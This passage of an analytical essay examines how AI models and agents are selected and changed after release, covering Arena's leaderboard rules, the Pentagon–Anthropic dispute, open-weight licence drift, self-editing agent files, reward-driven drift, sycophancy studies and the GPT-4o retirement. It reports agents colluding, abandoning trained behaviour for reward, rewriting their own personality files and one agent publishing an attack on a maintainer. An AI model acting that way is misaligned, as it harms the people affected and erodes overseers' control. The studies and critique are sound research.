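Arena has since addressed this problem. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, requires a developer who wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Since September 2025 Arena has also labelled the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, included a sentence allowing developers to choose a system prompt for a public model's entry, which Arena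 has since dropped.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every result, including those of unreleased variants, and setting a limit such as three variants per developer at a time. Arena still lets developers test several variants if it has the capacity, see the results in private and withdraw any model before its test is complete. The new rules reduce the effect of luck on the published score, but developers can still select for whatever wins votes.

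In 2026 Arena began ranking agents on more than votes. Agent Arena, launched in June, uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions to measure how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceive users about completing a task. A developer who used this index to choose between variants would select for something closer to honesty than to popularity.

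The exact scoring rule matters, though. Until late September, Arena's "steerability" score measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. An agent therefore earned no credit if it made no mistakes and had more chances to pass if it made many. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

Developers value these measurements. Constantin reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. This revenue doesn't show how many users a higher rank brings, so the leaderboard's influence on which variant a company releases is easier to establish than its influence on which company's model people use.

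### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A leaderboard combines many small choices, whereas a large buyer can remove a model from thousands of workplaces with one order. The US Department of War did this to Anthropic's model Claude in March 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered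 Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost 2–1 on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk, whether the department or its contractors used it. Anthropic therefore lost more than a single customer's contract.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The company also argued that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive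 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Selection on terms of use

The dispute concerned Anthropic's terms of use, not Claude's trained behavior. A contract and a trained refusal can prevent the same act, but a model may also refuse a task that the contract permits or carry out one that it forbids. Hegseth demanded a change to the contract, and Anthropic could have agreed to it without retraining Claude. The removal order then applied to the company's products in general, regardless of how each version behaved.

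The variation in this case was therefore among suppliers and their terms. The department favoured suppliers willing to accept any lawful use, and a supplier that accepts such a clause may keep it in later contracts, even if no model changes.

Choosing suppliers by their contract terms could still indirectly affect which dispositions a buyer gets in its models. If Claude happened to be more candid than its replacement, the department's staff would get less candid answers, even though candour had played no part in the decision. Companies may also train their models to refuse the uses that their contracts prohibit, in which case buyers who choose permissive contracts would tend to get more permissive models too. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from a single case.

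Anthropic's rivals had reason to adapt, since Hegseth's directive covered AI contracts in general and they could see the consequences of refusing. Anthropic has argued that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But the litigation concerns only Anthropic's treatment and doesn't establish that any rival changed its terms or models in response. To find out, researchers could compare rivals' contracts from before and after January 2026 and count how often successive versions of each rival's model refuse the same military and surveillance requests. A fall in refusals could have other causes, so they would also need to check for a similar fall in models the companies don't sell to the Pentagon.

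### What open-weight copies inherit

A developer has much less control over terms of use once other people can copy the model. Google's licence for its open-weight Gemma models, for example, restricts certain uses, including producing sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. Laufer and colleagues traced models and their derivatives on Hugging Face and found that when the licence changed from Gemma's, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these restrictions. Changing the label doesn't cancel the original agreement and may well breach it, but someone who finds the derivative may never learn that the restrictions existed.

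Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the descriptions that accompany each model. For one parent and one child, the mutation rate is

m = 1 − (traits they share) / (traits that either has)

If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists English, French and Spanish, they share two of four languages, so m is 0.5. A model has only one licence and one main task, so for these traits m is either 0 or 1, and its average is the proportion of children that differ from their parent. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and the task changed in 23%.

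The licence changes also had a consistent direction, broadly from restrictive or commercial to permissive. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went the same way along the list. If the changes were random, each would be about as common as its reverse. Derivatives also tended to support fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English. Their documentation was about half as long, and in around 30% of derivatives it included text indicating that software had generated it.

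Consistent changes can make two children of the same model more alike than either is to its parent, as Laufer and colleagues observed. Suppose 80% of children independently switch from label X to label Y. A child then matches its parent 20% of the time, but two siblings match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If siblings change independently, this pattern requires a mutation rate above 50%. The rate for licences is 15%, so a child matches its parent 85% of the time and two siblings match at most about 75% of the time. Licences alone therefore can't produce the pattern under independent changes. It must come from parts of the description that change more often, or from families in which most children change together, for instance because their makers used the same software.

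Laufer and colleagues interpret the drift as a response to pressures in the environment, such as programmers' preference for open licences and demand for English-language products. They may be right, but the drift isn't yet evidence of selection. In the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the second term. The selection term would be positive only if models with permissive licences also had more descendants or users than models with restrictive ones. The drift figures don't measure this.

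The answer could also depend on how one measures success. In the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues used, the most downloaded model was an explicit-image detector, but the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A detector can be extremely useful without changes, while people who want pictures in a particular style have a reason to modify a generator.

None of these measures directly covers dispositions. Programmers publish versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, and these may spread faster than the originals, but licences and task labels wouldn't show whether they do. To find evidence of selection against refusal, researchers would need to compare download and descendant counts for modified and unmodified versions of the same parent. They would also need to test how each version behaves, since a model's name or description may exaggerate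 the change. The versions should be of similar age, because older models have had longer to accumulate downloads, and the counts should exclude automated downloads as far as possible.

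## Memory, prompts and self-revision after release

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model usually means changing its weights. Most businesses and users never do that, but they can change the text a model reads before it answers. This text includes an agent's instructions, personality file and stored notes. Some agents also rewrite these files themselves.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured how a single stored note about a user affects which sources a model cites. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Hagar fixed the search results in advance, so within each model only the note varied. Over 3,000 trials, a note saying that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33–39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited, which is roughly the intended effect. But a note saying that the user distrusted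 mainstream media also increased citations of sources presenting misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, although no user had asked for such sources. The size of this effect varied a lot between models.

Agents with memory differ in how far they revise themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving only if some signal of success guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that stores every conversation doesn't qualify, because nothing guides what it keeps. It also distinguishes changes to prompts and memory, which people can undo, from changes to weights, which nobody can reverse precisely.

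### One agent over a week

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an AI agent on one's own computer, keeps most of what distinguishes one agent from another in text files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts them into three groups:

- Identity: SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and values, and other files with its operating rules and a profile of the owner.
- Knowledge: MEMORY.md, which holds facts and preferences the agent has learned.
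- Capability: a folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts for particular tasks.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends an agent's identity files to the model on every turn. The agent also keeps a daily log and can search its notes. It can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions.

Suppose a bookseller installs such an agent on a Monday. In a set-up conversation she gives it a name and a personality, which go into the identity files. On Tuesday she mentions that the shop closes early on Thursdays, and the agent writes this in the day's log. On Wednesday they spend hours on invoices, until the conversation is too long for the model to take in at once. Before compressing the older part, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent records a supplier's discount but not why the bookseller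 distrusted one invoice.

On Thursday she adds a public skill for writing newsletters. On Friday she complains that her agent's emails are timid, and the agent adds "be direct" to SOUL.md. On Saturday she switches to another company's model.

When she starts a new session on Sunday, the agent has new weights but the same files. It can look up the early closing and the discount, and it still has the newsletter skill. Her reason for distrusting the invoice is gone. The instruction "Be direct" now applies to every task, so the agent may also be blunter with customers, although she complained only about emails. If we trace the agent's lineage through its files, it continues across the change of model.

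### Undoing a change

The bookseller could restore Friday's version of SOUL.md, but that might not bring back the agent's old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* tested this in a 2026 experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment replaced a self-description that stressed caution with one that stressed quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories under the new one. After the original description was restored, the agent's answers still showed the newer trait because it had kept its memories. The experiment was small and used one model, but it suggests that an owner who wants the old behaviour back has to check the agent's memories as well.

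Conversely, *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a long-running agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that lost its persona but kept the memory of having had it.

A single long session can change an agent's manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave 23 models transcripts of long coding sessions and compared each model's replies with its replies after filler text. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed. Compressing the conversation did not reliably reset them. The transcripts came from other models' sessions, however, so the study does not show how far each model would drift during its own work.

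### Agents that learn from their own rewards

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let agents read a growing record of their own actions and rewards. They argue that such experience can override the behaviour developers trained into the agents. In their first test, an agent solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7 units from its reward, or by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent worked through one simple problem in the first round, two in the second and so on up to five, and each round ended with a test on hard problems.

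The agents were GPT-4.1 mini and three versions of a small Qwen model. Han and colleagues had trained two of the Qwen versions to use the tool when appropriate, one with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Tool use, before | Tool use, after five rounds | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
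| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Tool use fell furthest in the two versions trained to use the tool. Han and colleagues describe the drift as a move towards self-interested strategies, but their prices make it look more like a habit that suited simple problems and was carried over to hard ones. The tool costs an extra 0.5 units, so on a simple problem it is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by 42 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 1.2). On a hard problem, 10 points are enough. Skipping the tool was sensible on simple problems, but on hard ones it cost the agents more than it saved. The GRPO version's tool use on hard problems fell by 40 percentage points, which saved 0.20 units per problem, but its accuracy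 fell by 14 points, which cost 0.70. The other three agents also lost on balance.

The fall in accuracy is also less certain than the fall in tool use. The percentages all fit a test of 157 problems, which would mean the untrained Qwen's accuracy fell by only seven problems. The DPO version's accuracy fluctuated between 43% and 53% after the first round. The figures don't show a clear tipping point either, since tool use declined over several rounds.

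A second test had eight copies of a larger Qwen model choose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, it shrank by 20%, while everyone else's stayed the same. Colluding therefore paid on average only if success was more likely than failure. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. All the agents then saw what everyone had done and earned. Over three rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were needed, which weakened the effect of the training. It fell, often almost to zero, when six or eight were needed, which reinforced the training. In one run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, "collusion" meant sharing information, which many people would call cooperation.

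Training held up better in the third test, where groups of agents bargained over a number that some had to push up and others down. Over six rounds, the DPO-trained version rarely abandoned its assigned side, while untrained Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini did so increasingly often.

### Tedious work and notes to future workers

An agent's experience at work may also change the opinions it expresses. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* that the idea for an experiment on this came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a few agents had posted about Marxism and others had upvoted them. Hall and Nguyen (2026), who worked with Alex Imas, report the results in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*

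In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each played "Worker C", who summarises a technical document for a manager. For half the agents, the manager soon accepted the work and gave clear feedback. For the others, it rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. The researchers separately varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether poor workers risked being shut down. Each agent then rated political statements from 1 to 7.

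Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system. The statement that gained the most support was "Society needs radical restructuring." Unequal pay and a rude manager made no big difference. Claude was the only model that also became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions.

The average shift was 2–5% of the scale, or a few tenths of a point at most. Hall and Nguyen call the effect on Claude medium to large because it was 0.6 standard deviations. If Claude's answers moved by 0.3 points, their standard deviation was only about 0.5 points, so the effect looks large partly because Claude gave similar answers each time.

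In a follow-up of 320 sessions, researchers asked agents to write a short note to a future instance of themselves. The notes seldom mentioned politics but nearly always described the work. New agents then read the notes and did the easier version of the task. On average, those with notes from overworked predecessors expressed more radical views than they would have after the easy work alone. Passing notes between sessions is realistic, since programmers do ask agents to record lessons for later use. But the researchers asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites more reflection than a request for working methods would.

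### Role-play and sensitivity to wording

The post says that the agents were in a sense role-playing. A language model is trained on many complaints about pointless work, and a session full of unexplained rejections may lead it to produce similar complaints. Hall suspects Reddit in particular, while Imas told Lichtenberg that nobody can trace the effect to any one source. Some of the agents' writing also suggested that they recognised they were in an experiment.

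The tedious work may also have brought out a tendency the models already had. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models avoided tedious tasks when given a choice, and a comparison with creative tasks showed that task length alone did not explain this.

Role-play is even harder to rule out in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a small Llama model played a person from a US survey, and another tried to make that character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. The second copy succeeded, most strongly with beliefs the character already held. Related beliefs also shifted while unrelated ones stayed fairly stable, so the model wasn't just giving higher ratings to everything. But a model that was only playing the character consistently would also adjust its related beliefs.

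A simpler explanation is that the agents are sensitive to wording. Five rejections add a lot of text, and different text of the same length might also have changed the answers. ContextEcho's filler condition controls for this. Researchers could also reword the same experience in several ways and check whether the shift remains. They should measure what agents do, too. *MicroVerse* (2026), which tracks 25 simulated agents as they revise their own identity profiles, warns that a revised profile does not by itself show that an agent's actions have changed. Hall expects political views to affect actions, but he and his colleagues had not yet tested this.

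If a shift in behavior disappears when someone removes the text that caused it, the model's own disposition has not changed. The agent's disposition may have, though, because an agent includes its files. A role reloaded from a personality file at the start of every session can be as stable as a trained habit while the file remains. For the people who deal with the agent, how many situations the role affects then matters more than whether it is role-play.

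### Who wrote the personality file?

Outside the laboratory, it's often unclear whether an agent or its owner made a change. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, and the agent published a long attack on him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the SOUL.md that the agent's anonymous owner later shared.

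Rathbun's file seems to have at least two authors and possibly three. Some of it came from OpenClaw's standard template. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), the template tells agents to "have opinions", which Rathbun's file changes to "Have strong opinions." The owner probably wrote the line that calls the agent a "scientific programming God", since it contains a grammatical mistake that looks human. Other lines read more like AI writing, and the agent may have written them, since the template invites agents to edit the file. The owner did not know when "Don't stand down" was added.

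Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without the owner's direction. This includes the possibilities that the owner made SOUL.md combative and that the agent did so through its own edits, and he thinks a mixture of the two is most likely. He estimates a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and the owner's account may be false. A dated edit history of SOUL.md would have shown who wrote which lines, but not who ordered the post.

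Researchers who study Moltbook from outside have even less information. Owners' configuration files sit on private machines, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that they are not accessible from the site. Moltbook also supplies its own instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent joins by installing a skill that has it fetch a file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow the steps. The file includes the instruction to "be the friend who shows up". An agent that comments every half hour may therefore be sociable because of Moltbook's instructions, regardless of what its owner or its own experience has contributed.

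Researchers can separate these influences by running their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, and each comparison varied only the personality file, the model or the operating rules. It barred the agents from editing SOUL.md, citing Shambaugh's case. In *Agents of Chaos*, six agents could edit everything for two weeks, but humans still initiated most of their actions. The agents rarely used OpenClaw's scheduling tools to pursue goals on their own, although some of those tools were faulty. An owner's influence may remain large even when an agent can revise itself.

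### Does the change pass to other agents?

A changed agent matters for selection only if other agents can inherit the change. The cases differ in this respect.

| Case | What carries the change | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics agents that stopped using a tool | The agent's own record of rewards | No further than that agent |
| Colluding agents | A record that all eight could read | Through the group, over three rounds |
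| Overworked agents | A note that the researchers passed on | To one further generation, in stated opinions |
| Radicalised Llama agents | A conversation | From one agent to another, within 30 turns |
| MJ Rathbun | SOUL.md | No copies reported |
| Moltbook's instructions | A file on Moltbook's server | To every agent that fetches and follows it |

The notes to future workers come closest to inheritance from parent to offspring, but one handover is little evidence of how long a trait will last. If each handover preserved half of the shift in opinion, only about 3% would be left after five handovers, but the shift could grow if each generation added its own complaints. Researchers could test this by having each new agent write the note for the next, with some chains starting from easy work for comparison.

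Moltbook's file spreads a behaviour widely without selection. If the site rewrote the instructions, most of its agents could change within half an hour without any of them gaining or losing users. That change belongs to the second term of the Price equation. OpenClaw's template similarly gives every new agent the same starting text, which the agent or its owner can later edit.

Public skills are better candidates for selection. People can copy them exactly, and agents can get them from ClawHub, a public library where rival skills for the same task may spread at different rates. Owners and agents choose which skills to use, whereas the experimenters chose which prompts to copy in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. As with open-weight models, evidence of selection would require records of copying and descent as well as tests of behaviour. Researchers could run the same agent with each version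 of a skill and check whether the popular versions made it more flattering or more careless, for example. A useful skill can also spread a careless instruction that nobody chose it for, much as wrong answers spread along with short ones in the arithmetic market.

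## How AI systems change the people and places that judge them

Whether a skill or a prompt spreads depends on the people and markets that receive it, and AI agents may change these people and markets. For example, users grow attached to an assistant, sellers rewrite product descriptions that AI shoppers will read, and one chatbot's text ends up in the training data of the next. Any of these could be niche construction if the agent changes its surroundings, the change lasts, and it alters selection on the traits of the agent or its successors.

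### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one post, with 10,000 upvotes, from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman said GPT-4o would return. He added that OpenAI would watch how much subscribers used the old model before deciding how long to keep it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign to save GPT-4o by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

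GPT-4o's position remained insecure. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In November seven new lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. That month a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." The writer later deleted the post, which Wu quotes.

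On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A petition, *Save GPT-4o*, objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. If free users lacked the option, the share among users who had it could be much higher than 0.1%. If one user in twenty could select GPT-4o, the share among them would be 2%. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many users could.

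The retirement went ahead, but the campaign continued. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February. 量子位 reports that by 11 October an older petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while the one asking OpenAI to release the weights had 472. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users had started building their own versions before the retirement. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API, but *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

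### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed relational attachment, treating the model as a friend, partner or source of comfort. One user, who had named an assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described relying on the model for practical purposes, such as a creative business. Some posts expressed both, and about two-thirds expressed neither.

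Loss of choice seems to have mattered as well. Of the posts that mentioned it, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. Lai suggests that being forced to switch turned private disappointment into collective protest. That is plausible, but the data show only an association. The two measures are also close in meaning, because complaining about losing a choice is similar to claiming a right to choose, even though no phrase counted towards both.

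Wu collected a much larger sample, of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model under discussion, to classify the posts, with up to two reasons for each. Both samples, Lai's from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, come from people who chose to campaign, so neither study can show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

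### Did GPT-4o's style create the demand for it?

Most people used GPT-4o because it was the default, and they grew accustomed to it. This fits the idea that the model shaped the taste that later protected it. But its style could also have suited a taste people already had, or they may have disliked losing something familiar. People were attached to other models too. A few days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3, and Platformer notes that some ChatGPT users missed o3, a reasoning model with a different manner.

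*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model went through 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, five times each, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. If a distinctive warmth had created the demand for GPT-4o, one might expect its replacements to score lower.

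The models differed more in how they gave advice and recognised crises. GPT-4o was the most cautious about giving advice but the worst at recognising a crisis. In one conversation, where a 17-year-old disclosed a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the danger fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Users' affection for a model is therefore a poor guide to how safely it responds to them.

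The empathy result is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. All three models had instructions to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their usual manner, and their scores were close to the maximum. The first author's company owns the automated judge, and no human experts checked its scores. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the GPT-5 that many protesters complained about. The GPT-4o in the test may not have been the version they loved, because OpenAI never issued a fixed copy of the one ChatGPT used from March 2025, as Wu points out. Finding no significant differences under these conditions doesn't show that users imagined the change.

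A better test would compare people who had used GPT-4o for a year with similar people who had joined ChatGPT a few weeks before August 2025. Both groups would try GPT-4o and GPT-5 without labels. If the long-term users preferred GPT-4o more strongly, habit would be a better explanation than a taste they had all along. The groups would need careful matching, since people who disliked GPT-4o would have been more likely to leave during the year.

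Whatever its cause, users' attachment to GPT-4o affected selection. It lasted more than a year among campaigners, and users' complaints led OpenAI to bring the model back for about six months after removing it. OpenAI also says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth. In the Price equation, keeping GPT-4o in use counts as selection, while redesigning its successors belongs to the second term. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 too, on 11 March 2026. If the warmth outlived that version, it did so because OpenAI built it into later models.

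### Experiments on what people come to prefer

People who join a campaign differ from other users, so measuring the effect of exposure requires randomised experiments. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI system or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned the partner at random. After five minutes of chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI system would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had asked for a human.

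A preference stated right after a chat may fade, so the researchers also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, 981 participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human; they could say yes to both.

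| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT hardly changed their preferences, so using it was not enough to shift them. But the group that discussed personal topics started 11 percentage points above the non-personal group, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce in groups of this size. Dropout may have contributed, because only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found a clear effect. They measured what people said they would do and did not follow participants after the trial to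 see whether the shift lasted.

These experiments compare AI with people, so they don't show whether flattering assistants gain more from the shift than candid ones. There is a hint that they might, because people whose chats contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. But sharing more problems predicted this preference almost as strongly, and people who shared more problems probably also received more validation.

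Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged users' views, or none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, that gap was 0.37 points smaller than for people with the neutral assistant. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

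So a sycophantic assistant draws users away from other advisers more than a neutral one does. That could happen without any change in users' tastes, since people may like flattery from the start, and the difference in advice-seeking appeared early in the study. Another measure fits a change in the users better. People felt increasingly understood by their assistant over the three weeks, and the rise was steeper with the sycophantic one. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise could not have come from their learning more about each user.

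In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant as the one they would most like to keep talking to. Combining the two designs would provide the missing test of whether exposure changes this preference. After three weeks with one style, everyone would try the same three unlabelled assistants and choose again. If people who had used the sycophantic assistant chose it more often than those who had used a neutral one, exposure would have increased their taste for flattery, as in one version of the earlier flattery model. They would have tired of it if they chose it less often.

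Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should expect effects of this kind. They present no new data, but review research in psychology and economics suggesting that people often form preferences as they choose and act. Making a choice changes a preference most when that preference was already weak or uncertain. This may apply well to chatbots, because few people had firm views on how a chatbot should talk before they used one. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish immediate wants from goals, identities and values. The experiments so far concern whom people want to talk to, and a change in that preference need not change their values.

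### Product listings that suit AI shoppers

Assistants that browse and shop give sellers a reason to write for machines. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a mecha-nudge as a subtle change in how a choice is presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add the phrase "high customer satisfaction" to a listing, which may influence a shopping agent even if a person who can see the reviews ignores it. Sellers may also create mecha-nudges unintentionally by copying the wording of successful rivals.

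The researchers looked for this in more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. About 1.06 million dated from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, decided whether to select or pass over each listing. Frey and Ethayarajh then trained one Llama model to predict those decisions from the listing's text, and another to predict them without it. The usable information in a listing, measured in bits, is

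log₂ P(decision, given the text) − log₂ P(decision, without the text)

The sample contained equal numbers of selected and rejected listings, so the best prediction without the text is 50%. If the text lets the model give the actual decision a probability of 90%, the listing contains about 0.85 bits of information about the decision (log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5). A perfect prediction would give 1 bit.

Listings from before ChatGPT averaged 0.645 bits, 0.355 below the maximum. Later listings averaged 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the possible increase. Raising the probability given to the correct decision from 78% to 86% for every listing would have roughly the same effect. A listing also scores higher if it makes rejection easier to predict, so the increase doesn't mean that AI shoppers had become more likely to buy.

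Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations for the increase. To check whether sellers had started using AI to write their listings, they had GPT-5-mini reword old ones, which raised the information by only 0.019 bits. Descriptions of prescription drugs, which follow standard templates, showed no increase over the same period. Controlling for price, ratings and reviews reduced the estimate for Etsy, but only to 0.117 bits. In a study with human readers, newer listings contained 0.015 bits less information about people's own choices, a difference consistent with no change.

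The timing is harder to explain, because information jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot could not read live listings. It then declined, and rose again from late 2024, after ChatGPT Search had made live browsing possible. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have started writing for AI too early and found that it did not benefit them. The later rise fits an effect of AI shoppers better than the first jump does. All the listings come from a November 2025 snapshot, so the oldest are those sellers had kept for at least three years, and they may differ from listings that disappeared. But the trend was flat before ChatGPT's release, which counts against a gradual effect of listing age.

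The researchers acknowledge that observational data can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers meant to steer AI agents. The commercial evidence has the same limitation. Among newer listings that GPT-5-mini selected, one extra bit was associated with 81.9% more reviews, a rough proxy for sales. The figure fell to 15.5% when the researchers compared listings from the same seller and adjusted for their age. At that rate, the average rise of 0.143 bits would correspond to only about 2% more reviews.

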